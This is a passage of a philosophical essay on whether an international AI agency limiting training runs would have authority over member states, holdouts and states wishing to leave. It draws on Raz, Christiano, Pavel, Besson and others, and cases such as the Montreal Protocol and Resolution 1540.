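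A duty to others also doesn't by itself exclude opposing reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Raz both argue that the importance of a goal such as justice gives people only an ordinary reason to help achieve it, which they may weigh against other reasons. Pre-emption also requires that a state would do worse by weighing the reasons itself. Himma thinks, as he does about soldiers' orders, that it is usually enough to give a directive great weight. Many patients with cancer or AIDS, for example, check their doctors' advice against the latest research. But he allows for exceptions where second-guessing an expert greatly increases the risk of a disastrous mistake. The leading state's case is probably one of these exceptions because, although the state is competent, it stands to make money from finding that the run is safe, and a mistake could be disastrous.

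In Himma's other main example, the officials of an imaginary country, Coercia, always require exactly what reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. He thinks the regime is plainly illegitimate, even though it passes the normal justification thesis. Raz can point to his separate independence condition, and he repeated in 2010 that meeting the thesis is not enough for authority. Still, an AI agency that set ideal limits but ignored everything its poorer members told it would be a fairly close parallel. Those members would have to avoid endangering others, but it is hard to believe that the agency's officials would have the right to command them.

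### Creating a duty or triggering one

Suppose smoke fills a railway carriage, and a volunteer shouts that everyone should leave by the rear door. The passengers already had a duty to use whichever exit would let everybody get out safely. Because of the shout, each passenger now expects the others to use the rear door, so they should all use it. The volunteer has changed what they ought to do without having any right to command them.

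The philosopher David Enoch would call this triggering a reason, which means changing the facts so that a conditional reason people already had now applies to them. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, he distinguishes triggering from pointing out a reason that already applies, and from giving a reason in a more robust sense. According to the legal philosopher Brian Bix, Enoch concludes that there is no great mystery in how law gives people reasons, because it does so the same way most other things do.

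The agency's vote would fit this description. The parties already had a duty to keep to any reasonable limit that the others were keeping to, and the vote led them all to expect a limit half the old one. The duty this triggered is still a real duty, and the follower didn't have it the day before the vote. Raz also holds that directives get their force from reasons that already applied. Enoch's account therefore explains how the agency could create duties, and challenges only the idea that its commands have some special force of their own.

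But triggering a reason does not distinguish authority from other influences on people, since a robber's threat or a stranger falling into a canal also triggers one. Owens describes a command more narrowly, as an attempt to put someone under an obligation by communicating the intention to do so. The agency makes such an attempt when it votes, but a newspaper predicting the result does not.

The difference matters when the agency's figure isn't the obvious one. Suppose a newspaper reports that the agency will cut the limit by a third, and laboratories everywhere begin to plan for that, but the agency then votes to cut it by half. If the vote served only to mark the most obvious figure to coordinate on, each government would have to work out which figure the others now found more obvious. The parties created the agency to avoid this. They have a reason to treat its votes as final even when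 another figure is better known, because they will need to change the limit together many times.

In an established treaty, then, the vote does more than mark a convenient point, because the parties already have a practice of treating the agency's decisions as settling the matter. The volunteer on the train has no such practice to rely on. *The Role of Authority* similarly argues that being able to play a role isn't enough to give someone authority, and that justifying the authority of chefs, teachers or parents means justifying the practices in which they have those roles. A new AI agency would have hardly any practice behind it, so its first few votes might be only useful signals.

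### Less demanding kinds of authority

Star and Delmas side with Raz on Darwall's examples, but they think Raz and Darwall both start from too narrow an idea of authority. They define it more broadly, as a matter of being justifiably subject to directives from outside oneself, and treat practical authority as the kind that concerns action rather than belief. If a stranger shouts that the ice under your feet is giving way, you ought to take notice, and Star and Delmas count the shout as authoritative even if you owe the stranger nothing.

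Star and Delmas also compare a hired life coach with a stranger who has secretly collected equally accurate information about the client. Most people would say that only the coach has authority. Darwall could explain this by the contract. Star and Delmas suggest that the client has good grounds to trust the coach and none to trust the stranger, an explanation Raz could also give. They would even say that a reliable alarm clock has authority.

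On this view, the agency could have authority over the leading state if it were reliable and the state had good grounds to trust it. The alarm in the data centre might have authority too. The view is coherent, but it gives the follower too little ground for complaint. The follower gave up a valuable run of its own, and if it learns of the secret run, it will want to say that the leading state wronged it, not just that the state ignored good guidance.

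The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum weakens the idea of authority differently. Zhu (2012) explains in *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power* that Applbaum thinks a legitimate government has the power to change people's moral situation without necessarily giving them a moral duty to obey. Its laws create institutional duties and may make it permissible to enforce them. Applbaum wants to leave room for civil disobedience. He thinks a genuine duty is conclusive, so if people had a duty to obey every legitimate law, they could never be justified in breaking one.

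Applied to the treaty, this would mean that after the vote the other parties could cut off the leading state's chip supply if it exceeded the limit, and the leading state would have no right to complain. This would leave open whether the leading state had a duty to cancel the run.

Zhu answers that duties can be outweighed, so someone who breaks an unjust law may be breaching a real duty to fulfil a weightier one. This seems right, and it removes Applbaum's main reason for avoiding a duty to obey. Zhu also points out that Applbaum's view includes more than a bare power, because it gives people a duty not to resist enforcement in certain ways.

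The secrecy matters because of that duty. A state that announced its run, explained why it thought the limit was mistaken and accepted the penalty would resemble someone engaged in civil disobedience. The leading state instead plans to hide the data centre so that nobody can enforce the limit, which would probably be wrong even on Applbaum's account.

### Who could demand an explanation?

Suppose the leading state goes ahead, the run turns out to be harmless, and a whistleblower reveals it a year later.

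The twenty-nine other parties can demand an explanation, because the leading state broke its promise to them and took advantage of their restraint. The people whom the run put at risk, including citizens of the holdout and of the leading state itself, have a different complaint, which doesn't depend on the treaty. Even though nothing went wrong, they can object that a government risked their lives because it was certain of its own judgment. Darwall would add that anyone, as "a representative of the moral community", may blame a wrongdoer.

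It is less clear whether the leading state has also wronged the agency, and Raz's writings are hard to reconcile on this point. He writes in *The Morality of Freedom*, in a passage Himma quotes, that legitimate authorities "are owed a duty of obedience". But according to Star and Delmas, he rejects the idea that practical authority involves a standing to hold people accountable in his 2010 reply to Darwall. Owens thinks a command can bind someone who doesn't owe obedience to the person who gave it.

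That separation fits the agency's position. The agency can't be killed and has no training run to give up, so it is hard to see how the secret run could wrong the agency itself. It could still question the leading state on behalf of those who have a complaint, much as an auditor questions a company's directors for the shareholders. Billions of people can't cross-examine a government directly, and the parties have already given the agency the job of inspecting data centres.

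The power to punish needs a further justification. Himma notes that if someone else's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but you normally have no right to punish them. Similarly, the people at risk might have a strong complaint against the leading state without being entitled to penalise it or to authorise the agency to do so. The parties could give the agency that power in the treaty, but only over states that had joined.

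Obeying the agency would also change who has to answer for mistakes. Owens argues that someone who obeys a binding command can refer critics to whoever gave it. If the follower cancels a run and patients miss out on a new drug, its government can refer their complaints to the agency. The leading state would have had to answer to the survivors itself if its secret run had ended in disaster.

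## Does authority over a state depend on its consent?

On the traditional view of international law, only rules that a state has accepted can bind it. On this view, the agency can tell the follower what to do only because the follower agreed to this. A lawyer in the follower's foreign ministry would therefore probably ask what the follower had signed, rather than whether the agency makes states better at avoiding catastrophes.

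The best-known statement of this view comes from a court case over a 1926 collision on the high seas between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. Eight people on the Turkish ship died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey because it found no rule against the prosecution. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, quotes the court's reasoning that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will", so nobody may presume restrictions on their independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the International Court of Justice still called consent, alongside sovereignty, "the very basis of international law" in 1996.

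The traditional view that a state is bound only by rules it has consented to is too simple as a description of all international law, and H. L. A. Hart suspected that it owed more to dogma than to the facts. A newly independent state has to obey customary rules that predate it, and no state can opt out of the bans on genocide and torture. But a treaty legally binds a state only if that state consents, so the traditional view fits a new AI treaty better than it fits most other parts of international law.

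### What consent protects

Pavel sets out the moral case for consent before criticising it. Requiring consent protects the legal equality of states, because no group of them can impose a new rule on the rest. It also protects self-government, because a rule imposed from outside takes a decision away from a state's citizens. And it guards against paternalism, since each government can decide which rules are good for its people.

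Weak states have the most to gain from a rule that treaties bind only the states that consent to them. Suppose the leading AI state and two allies proposed a limit on training runs that exempted laboratories already above it, and all of those laboratories were their own. Under this rule, other states could avoid being bound by refusing to sign. Besson's *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016) connects consent with reasonable disagreement among democratic states, and Pavel quotes it on how consent helps small states resist domination by large ones.

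But the right to refuse a rule doesn't protect a state from what others do without one. Pavel argues that unlimited freedom protects a state's sovereignty poorly when every other state has it too. The argument is borrowed from Immanuel Kant, who applied it to people living without a government. Such people may have rights, but they disagree about where each person's rights end, nobody has the standing to settle the matter for everyone, and nobody can be sure that others will show the same restraint. States without common rules are in much the same position. If the leading state starts a dangerous run, the follower keeps its full legal independence but has no say over whether its people survive. Pavel also points out that the charge of paternalism fails here, because a rule that stops one state from harming others isn't meant for that state's own good.

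The case for requiring a state's consent is strong when powerful states want to impose rules on weak ones, but much less so when they want to avoid rules that would protect weak ones. Both situations are likely in AI diplomacy.

### Qualified to rule, or ruling?

Raz takes up consent when considering the objection that his service conception shows only who is qualified to have authority, not who has it. Nobody has to obey the best candidate for a judgeship until someone appoints her.

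Raz's answer relies on his view that a political authority can be legitimate only if people actually follow it. If a group of universities set up a rival AI agency with equally good scientists and its own published limit, a state that followed the rival would be keeping to a limit that nobody else observed. Only the treaty's agency could coordinate the thirty parties, so only it has a claim to authority over them as a coordinator.

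This works well once one agency is established, but not if two agencies have fifteen member states each, because neither can then provide the common limit that states need. It also has an unwelcome result if the leading state announces a limit and frightens the others into observing it. The other states might do better under that limit than in a race, so the leading state would seem to pass Raz's test. Many people would say that it lacks something the treaty's agency has, namely the agreement of the states it commands.

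### Raz's case against relying on consent

Consent seems to fill the gap, since it would explain why this agency has authority and an equally competent rival does not. It also seems to answer the moral worry about submitting to someone else's will, since each state chose to submit.

Raz thinks consent does less to establish authority than people suppose. We have many duties that we never agreed to, such as the duty not to assault strangers. Likewise, a state has a duty not to poison a river that flows into a neighboring country, even if it has ratified nothing. It is unclear why the duty to obey an authority should be different. A defender of consent can answer that nobody chose the content of those other duties, whereas an authority decides what its subjects must do. This is a fair answer, but it means that consent has to justify one party's power to decide for another.

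To show why that is difficult, Raz compares accepting an authority with accepting an invitation to a party. A guest who says she will come has a duty to turn up, and her acceptance seems to explain the duty. She knows roughly what she has agreed to, and it will be over by the end of the evening. A person who agrees to obey someone's future orders doesn't know what they will be. In the extreme case she agrees to become a slave, and most people think such an agreement wouldn't bind her even if she made it freely. If putting one's will under another's is troubling, a person who consents to it has done the troubling thing herself, so her consent needs its own justification.

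Raz also argues that consent binds only when some other consideration makes it binding. A patient's signature lets a surgeon operate because it is valuable for people to control what happens to their bodies, and that value doesn't come from the signature. With authority, the independent consideration would presumably be that the arrangement helps people act on their reasons, in matters they don't need to decide for themselves. Those are the service conception's own conditions, so consent seems unnecessary when they are met and insufficient when they aren't.

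That dilemma is a little too simple, because consent can make a difference even when there is good reason to give it. Carol, the excellent investment counsellor, has no authority over David's money, but she might acquire some if he hired her and agreed to follow her instructions for a year, which her skill would make sensible. Scherz gives consent this role for states in matters such as trade and investment, where a people may choose whether to join a treaty even if joining would be good for its economy. Raz's argument is more convincing about duties that people owe to others, because nobody needs David's permission to have a claim against him.

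### Is a treaty like a party invitation or like slavery?

Most treaties look more like the invitation. If the example treaty contained only a fixed limit, the follower would know before signing exactly which runs it could no longer license.

Germany once argued that even a specific duty could take away too much of its sovereignty. In 1921 it refused to let the steamer *Wimbledon* carry munitions through the Kiel Canal to Poland, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The Permanent Court ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that the right to enter into international engagements "is an attribute of state sovereignty", as Pavel quotes. On this reasoning, a state that accepts a duty uses its sovereignty rather than losing it.

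In *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017), Raz defines sovereignty as a matter of degree. A state that accepts a limit on AI training runs loses some sovereignty but keeps its parliament, courts and army. Unlike a slave, who has no means left to object, the state can press for better terms, and under most treaties it can eventually leave.

States also last much longer than people, which weakens the slavery comparison. Someone who sells herself into slavery gives away the only life she has, whereas a state outlives the government that signed the treaty, and its citizens can elect another. But after thirty years, many of the people living under the treaty will have been born after their government signed it. For them, the state's consent is more like a parent's signature on a child's behalf than a promise of their own.

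Scherz discusses an argument, derived from Kant, that consent matters more for states than for people without a government. People who are forced out of that condition and into a state at least gain courts and elections through which they can later approve of the state or change it. A state already has these institutions, and forcing it into an international body could damage them. Scherz takes this argument seriously but denies that it makes consent strictly necessary, because the freedom of people in other countries matters too.

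The agency's power to change the limit is closer to what worried Raz, though how close depends on the drafting. If the agency could cut the limit by no more than half in any one year, the follower could work out in advance that the limit after three years would be at least an eighth of the original. If the agency could instead forbid any activity that raised the risk from AI, it might order the follower to close its university computer science departments, and the follower could hardly have known it was agreeing to that. Provision (b) lies between these cases. It covers a single number but sets no minimum, so twenty of the thirty parties could vote to reduce that number almost to zero.

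An institution can also come to do more than its members agreed to. Scherz accepts that this may justify a state in withdrawing its consent, but argues that consent would be useless if states could constantly reconsider it. They should revoke it only if the institution fails to serve its purpose or violates people's equal autonomy, and they should consider what could replace it. Besson and Marti are more worried about delegation. They note that giving states' powers to international organisations often seems too dangerous unless the organisations first have democratic legitimacy, and they defend a principle of equal state consent to the organisations' law and decisions. If this principle required every party to accept every change, the ten states that voted against halving the limit could have blocked it, and the agency would have lost most of its ability to coordinate.

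Governments have sometimes accepted an open-ended power because they wanted its benefits. Pavel describes how settling a trade dispute used to depend on the parties' consent, until the World Trade Organization introduced a compulsory system with an appeals body. The United States was among the states that wanted the change. In 2019 the appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so even a power that states have formally accepted may need their continued cooperation.

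### Dworkin's criticism

Ronald Dworkin wanted to stop basing international law on consent. In *A New Philosophy for International Law* (2013), published after his death, he asked how anyone could change his moral situation "just by speaking a runic phrase". If promises create obligations, he argued, some more basic moral principle has to explain why. His principle of salience would give states duties under some treaties they never joined.

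Besson (2020), in *Sovereign States and their International Institutional Order*, identifies several complaints about consent in the essay. Consent gives too little guidance about how to interpret the law. It also can't explain why treaties are legally valid. If the follower has to keep the treaty because it consented, we still need to explain why consent binds. If the explanation is that the follower also consented to a rule that states must keep their agreements, that second consent needs explaining too. Eventually, there has to be a rule that binds states whether they accept it or not. As a basis for legitimacy, consent depends on the deeper principles that make promises binding.

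Dworkin looked for those principles in each state's duty to improve its own legitimacy. A government uses force against its citizens, and the international system is part of what gives it the right to do so. The government therefore has a duty to make that system less dangerous to them, including by helping to reduce threats that states can reduce only together. Dworkin had climate change in mind, but an AI catastrophe would also be such a threat.

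His criticism resembles Raz's point that consent needs support from something else. It is sound, but it doesn't show that consent is unimportant. A match needs oxygen to light, but if someone asks why it lit just now, the relevant answer is that somebody struck it. Similarly, a moral principle may explain why promises bind in general, while the follower's signature explains why the follower, unlike the holdout, has promised anything. For treaties, most of what defenders of consent need is that it explains which states have promised.

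In *A Reply to a Reply*, Svantesson (2015) defends Dworkin against the legal scholar Adam Chilton and reads Dworkin as showing that consent can't supply a "rule of recognition", the basic rule officials use to identify valid law. Even if that is right, it is a point about legal validity and doesn't settle whether a state has a moral duty to obey an agency it never agreed to.

Besson offers a more interesting reply. She accepts the criticism but gives consent a different role. In *Law Beyond the State*, a response to the philosopher Liam Murphy, she calls the argument that consent justifies international law's authority "long discredited", but says consent may still qualify that authority in a world where democracy exists mainly within states. In the surgery example, the reason to let a surgeon operate is her skill. The patient's consent doesn't make her more skilful, but she may not operate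 without it. Similarly, an agency's claim to authority could rest entirely on the service it provides and still fail when a democratic state has not agreed.

Raz's arguments don't refute this view, because it isn't a claim that consent justifies authority. Its weakness is that a training run can harm people outside the state that conducts it. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad knee, but we don't usually think someone with a deadly contagious disease may refuse to isolate. Besson's condition therefore seems right for burdens that fall within a state, such as growth it gives up for its own safety, but doubtful for limits that protect people elsewhere.

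### What a signature can still do

*State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) takes a position close to Raz's. It argues that states have a duty to obey international law only if they will realise justice better by following it than by following their own judgement. Choosing to submit to the law does not create this duty. On this view, consent is valuable when it tends to produce law that meets this condition, and in a few cases it may be valuable in itself, as an expression of trust in an institution.

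The most obvious thing consent adds to an AI treaty is a promise, which can outlast the agency's authority. Suppose the agency's best scientists leave and the follower's own experts become more reliable than those who remain. On Raz's test, the agency may lose its authority over some questions, but the follower has still given its word to twenty-nine other states. They could release it, but until they do, it may have to keep to a limit that it could have set better itself.

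A signature is also evidence that the treaty serves the state that signs it. Suppose half of the treaties proposed to a government would serve its people, and it signs 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others. Out of 100 proposals it signs 55, of which 40 serve its people, so a signed treaty has about a 73 per cent chance of serving them, compared with 50 per cent for a proposed one. The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully the government chooses. If it signs every treaty a powerful ally proposes, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

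Finally, states may be more likely to comply with rules they have agreed to. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament and new domestic laws, and it may leave a country with an office that licenses training runs. The philosopher Matt Lister, whom Pavel discusses, argues that international courts can't be effective without the consent of the states that appear before them. Pavel also reports that every state has ratified the treaties protecting the ozone layer and that compliance is close to 100 per cent. It's unclear how much ratification contributed to that compliance, since states may be most willing to ratify treaties that require what they already intend to do.

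Consent matters indirectly in Raz's own theory, through its effect on compliance. In the middle range of the earlier model of racing, a state should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and free ratification by both could give it that confidence. An AI agency might therefore have no authority until the major states had consented, even though their consent would not be what justified that authority.

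### Signing under threat

If the leading state had threatened to bomb the follower's data centres unless it joined the treaty, the follower's signature would have no legal effect. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

The leading state would be more likely to threaten to stop selling AI chips than to threaten force. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties procured by the unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. They settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure, so a treaty signed to keep access to chips would normally be valid.

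The moral line between bargaining and force is harder to draw. If the leading state would not otherwise have sold the follower its best chips, offering them in return for a signature looks like ordinary bargaining. Threatening to cut off chips overnight when the follower's hospitals and banks already depend on them is much closer to force. A promise made to escape such a threat creates at most a weak duty to the state that made the threat, although the other parties, who threatened nobody, may have relied on the promise.

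Somebody also has to decide whether a threat took place. Article 66 of the convention sets out procedures for settling disputes about whether a treaty is invalid, but Pavel reports that states have made more reservations to it than to any other clause. China and Russia, among others, have rejected its compulsory settlement procedures. Cuba objected that one party could take a dispute to a court or a conciliator without the other's consent. Pavel argues that states made these reservations to protect their own consent but left everyone's consent less secure, because a state that signed under duress may find no impartial body to hear its complaint.

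On the service conception, threatening a follower state into a treaty doesn't by itself deprive the treaty's agency of authority. If the treaty's limit makes the state's people and their neighbours much safer, it does so however the state came to join. This doesn't excuse the threat, just as a passenger forced into a lifeboat at gunpoint has a serious complaint against the person with the gun. But he should still row when the officer in charge tells him to, because everyone in the boat will drown otherwise.

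The comparison assumes that the officer is competent and divides the work fairly. Threats make fair terms less likely, since a state that can force others to sign has little need to offer them a good treaty. A coerced signature is therefore a reason to examine the treaty's burdens closely. If the terms are so bad that the follower would act better on its reasons without the treaty, the agency has no authority over it, and the follower has no valid promise to keep either.

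### Governments that don't represent their people

Many governments rule people who never consented to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore asks why international law should need these governments' consent if it could help prevent wars or serious abuses. It is strange to let a dictator veto a rule for the sake of his people's self-government, since they do not govern themselves.

The reverse case is just as awkward. Suppose a military junta seizes power in the follower and ratifies the treaty in return for diplomatic recognition. The ratification legally binds the country even after the junta falls. Scherz presumes that states speak for their peoples, and argues that ignoring the decisions of undemocratic or weak states would deny their people any international representation and "add insult to injury". But Scherz allows that the presumption can fail in particular circumstances.

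The presumption is easier to accept when a commitment is close to what the people already owe. The junta makes such a commitment on its people's behalf if it agrees to a limit that protects foreigners from a catastrophe. If it also promises the country's hydroelectric power to the leading state's data centres for thirty years, it commits its people to supplying electricity they owed nobody. Scherz mentions a similar worry about natural resources, where international law lets whoever controls a territory by force sell what belongs to its people. A later elected government would have a good case for keeping the limit and refusing to supply the power.

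Even democratic governments don't always speak for their people. Pavel notes that American officials helped to negotiate the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which the United States never ratified, and that few countries are united on foreign policy. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue for a strong presumption in favour of public deliberation and a popular choice when a treaty would significantly change a democracy's constitution or reduce its political self-determination. A limit on the largest training runs probably wouldn't do either, but a power to close any laboratory without appeal to a national court might.

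When a government doesn't represent its people, we can still ask what the people would have good reason to accept, whatever their rulers signed. John Rawls took roughly this approach in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where liberal peoples, and some non-liberal ones that he called decent, would agree on principles for dealing with one another. This agreement is hypothetical, so it can't bind anyone in the way a promise does. The argument depends on the reasons for agreeing, so it is much closer to the service conception than to a theory of actual consent.

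## Can a treaty bind states that refuse to join or want to leave?

The holdout state has the laboratories to start a dangerous training run and has made no promises. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't impose duties on it without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing.

A treaty rule can sometimes bind outsiders by becoming customary law, which Article 38 allows and which binds states generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the International Court of Justice regularly recognises customary rules without specific evidence that the states concerned consented. Custom probably won't help against the holdout, though, because it usually takes years of widespread practice to form, and a state that objects openly and persistently during that time is normally exempt. Custom also suits a general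 prohibition, such as the ban on genocide, much better than a number that an agency changes by vote.

### What the service conception implies for an outsider

Raz's normal justification thesis does not require a state to have signed the treaty, so the agency could have moral authority over a state that has no legal obligations to it.

Whether the agency has authority over a state that refuses to join depends on the reasons that already apply to that state. In the earlier model of racing, a state whose rivals hold back does better to race if only its own citizens' deaths matter, but better to hold back if deaths abroad count too. Deaths abroad are a reason for the state to hold back even if its government doesn't care about them, so the agency could have authority over it.

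Still, the agency in the example gives orders only to the treaty's parties, so the holdout hasn't disobeyed it. The agency could start giving orders to outsiders too. There is a precedent in Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter, which requires the organisation to ensure that non-members act in line with its principles as far as necessary for peace and security. But the agency would then be giving orders to a state that has no seat on it.

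An objection to Raz from the philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests why the missing seat matters. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) adapts Bernard Williams's case of a chemist called George. In this version, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is a worse scientist than the committed Nazis who might otherwise do the job, and he keeps his post by treating his orders as binding. Production slows, and obedience helps George act on his own reasons, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd.

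Raz could answer that the Nazis don't base their orders on the reasons that apply to George, as the dependence thesis requires. But Raz presents that thesis as a standard for how authorities should decide, so this answer would turn it into a condition for having authority. The change seems reasonable, and under it an agency run by the holdout's rivals would have authority over the holdout only if it gave real weight to the holdout's safety, growth and defence. The agency could do that even if the holdout had no seat, but a seat would let the holdout insist on it.

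### Aims that no state may ignore

In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) starts from state consent, which he defends because states are still the main means by which ordinary people can hold power to account. He also opposes letting a majority of states decide for all of them, because equal votes for states ignore differences in population and the majority could impose rules that don't fit a country's legal and political system. On his view, the thirty members couldn't simply vote the holdout into the treaty.

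Christiano nevertheless thinks that some aims are morally mandatory, meaning that states have a duty to pursue them and need to cooperate to do so. He lists international security, protecting people from grave human rights abuses, avoiding global environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and creating a decent system of trade. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be a natural addition, but states have made no comparable commitment on AI, and Christiano supports his list partly by pointing out that nearly all states have already endorsed its aims in treaties and declarations.

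States can share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Nobody knows for certain how to end severe poverty, for instance, so Christiano wants states to be free to refuse one scheme and try another. He calls this freedom a "qualified immunity" because a state can lose it by refusing for bad reasons. A state that stays out must propose a feasible alternative, or show that the treaty would impose a crushing or severely unfair burden. Its explanation can be mistaken, as long as reasonable people could accept it.

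Christiano considers a refusal irrational if it goes against nearly all informed scientists, as when a government denies that people are warming the climate. He considers it unscrupulous if the state wants to benefit from other states' efforts without sharing the burden. A refusal can also be self-defeating, just as there would be chaos if some drivers adopted better traffic rules while everyone else kept to the old ones.

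Suppose three ministers in the holdout state each defend its refusal to join. The defence minister argues that the state should overtake the members now that they have slowed down, which is plainly unscrupulous. The science minister's argument that the agency's limit is far too strict is harder to dismiss. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous larger training runs are, so a government can doubt a particular limit without defying science. The industry minister proposes testing finished models for safety instead of limiting training runs. Christiano would have to take this proposal seriously if it dealt with dangers that arise during training and didn't lead the members to give up their own restraint.

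His argument for letting states experiment is weaker for AI than for poverty. A country that tries a bad development policy loses time and money, and other countries can learn from its failure. A failed experiment with a training run might be the catastrophe everyone was trying to avoid. The argument still supports trying stricter limits or new ways of inspecting data centres.

Christiano leaves the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. If only treaty members judged, the holdout's judges would include rivals with an interest in rejecting its excuses. His demand for fair negotiation helps a little in judging refusals, because a holdout that had no part in drafting the treaty would have a better excuse than one that walked out of a fair conference. He thinks states should ideally bargain with equal power, or with power in proportion to their populations and what they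 have at stake. He suggests open multilateral conferences and coalitions of poorer countries as partial remedies for unequal power.

Scherz also puts the burden of justification on states that stay out. They must either join an existing institution that serves a mandatory purpose or set up a new one that credibly aims to. Scherz still gives consent some weight, because states reasonably disagree about what they owe foreigners and how to provide it, and some procedure has to authorise one answer. Scherz thinks a state's failure to agree to an institution may leave the institution's legitimacy in doubt, even when the state has a duty to agree.

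This is right, because having a duty to agree is different from having agreed. A state with no good excuse for staying out ought to join, but until it does, the members can't accuse it of breaking its word.

### Why this treaty and not another?

Even if the holdout must join something, it can ask why it should join the example treaty. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, raised the same problem for governments. His "particularity requirement" says that an account of political obligation must explain why citizens are specially bound to their own government. A duty to support just governments doesn't meet this requirement, because it applies to every just government in the world. Simmons doesn't think that living in a country explains the special obligation either, since someone who spends a month with friends in another just country doesn't transfer all her political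 obligations to its government. He looks instead to special relationships, such as those created by promises or by accepting benefits.

According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, Jeremy Waldron replies that outsiders needn't accept what a state tells them but must not undermine the state. By analogy, the holdout could refuse to admit the agency's inspectors but would have a duty not to bribe them when they visited other countries. This distinction is harder to maintain for training runs because each member's restraint depends on what its rivals do, so the holdout could undermine the treaty just by starting a large run at home.

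Suppose that fifteen other states set up a rival treaty. The example treaty limits the size of a training run, and the rival limits how many advanced chips a laboratory may own. Both have competent agencies and reduce the danger about equally. The holdout's duty to help prevent a catastrophe gives it a strong reason to join one of them, but no reason to prefer the example treaty. Writing about climate governance, Stilz makes it one condition of legitimate authority that morally mandatory cooperation requires that authority. If two AI agencies are equally good, the world may need one of them but not any particular one.

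The treaties could also interfere with each other. A laboratory with few chips can complete a very large run by taking longer, so a state that obeyed the rival treaty might exceed the example treaty's limit. If the example treaty's members then abandoned their restraint, the two treaties together might do less good than either alone. Christiano mentions a similar danger with borders: two groups of states using different standards might unintentionally go to war, even if one standard was better.

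If the example treaty already covers nearly every state that can build dangerous AI, the holdout should join it, because the rival treaty can't provide a common limit. If each treaty covers half of those states, the holdout could keep to both limits while pressing the two groups to agree on one. It shouldn't matter much which treaty came first, because otherwise the leading state could rush out a treaty that suited itself and dismiss every later proposal as self-defeating. Christiano's exception for severely unfair burdens would give other states some protection against this.

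On this answer, the holdout's duty to follow one treaty could disappear when a better one appeared. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, treats a similar result as a problem for theories of citizenship, since people don't normally think their political obligations depend on whether another just state exists. This is less of a problem for treaties, because although citizens may owe their country a kind of loyalty, it seems odd to think a state owes loyalty to an AI agency when a better one is available.

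### Disobedience, danger and pressure

If the holdout starts a dangerous run, the agency might accuse it of disobedience. That accusation assumes the treaty binds the holdout. The holdout could reply that it signed nothing, that it has no seat on the agency, and perhaps that it had a good reason to prefer another treaty.

People abroad could complain instead that the holdout is endangering their lives. The holdout can't reply that it never signed, because its duty not to impose serious risks on foreigners existed before the treaty. That duty is vaguer than the agency's limit, but it certainly rules out the most dangerous runs.

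Other states may try to stop such a run whether or not the agency has authority over the holdout. If a man fills his flat with cans of petrol, his neighbours may have them removed because they are dangerous, even though he never joined the residents' association or accepted its fire rules. Mild pressure may need even less justification. States are generally free not to sell advanced chips to one another unless they have promised to, so members could refuse to supply the holdout even if it had done nothing wrong.

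Coercion is harder to justify. Van der Vossen (2012) argues in *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* that a legitimate state's protection from foreign interference extends further than its right to command its own people. He imagines a generally decent state that forbids women to read romantic novels. Women there have no duty to obey the ban, but other states still may not coerce the government over it. So other states can't justify coercing a holdout just by showing that it has acted wrongly.

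Van der Vossen's argument, however, concerns how a state governs its own territory, and a training run that could kill people on other continents isn't a purely domestic matter. Christiano would allow pressure, and perhaps even coercion, against a state that refuses to cooperate without good reason, as long as the response is proportionate and prudent. Prudence could rule out many responses. If the state had nuclear weapons, for example, attacking its data centre might be more dangerous than the training run.

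### How existing agreements deal with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, put pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and exports to them from 1993. These rules placed duties only on members, so the treaty could do this without claiming authority over non-members.

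The protocol also allowed members to exempt an outsider from the import ban if they found that it was following the controls and had supplied data to prove it. This is close to what Christiano asks of a state that refuses to join. An AI treaty could similarly let members sell chips only to outsiders that kept to the limit and allowed inspectors to check. This rule would have little effect on a holdout that made its own chips.

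The United Nations Security Council went further on 28 April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. This required every state to deny support to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt laws and export controls to keep such weapons from them. The resolution applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it didn't impose that treaty on them. They had agreed to carry out the council's decisions when they joined the United Nations decades earlier, so its legal power over them still came from their consent, though they had given it in very general terms.

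A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license its private laboratories. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto it, and any of them that refused to join the treaty surely would. Resolution 1540 was also easier for the nuclear powers to accept because it dealt with weapons held by others and did not limit their own arsenals. A limit on government AI projects would be much harder to pass.

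### When a member wants to leave

Treaties differ greatly in how easily members can leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual understanding of the United Nations Charter is that states can't unilaterally withdraw from it. A party to the Council of Europe's convention on AI can leave about three months after giving notice, without giving a reason. Christiano would require a state to explain itself if it leaves a treaty with a mandatory aim, just as it must if it refuses to join one.

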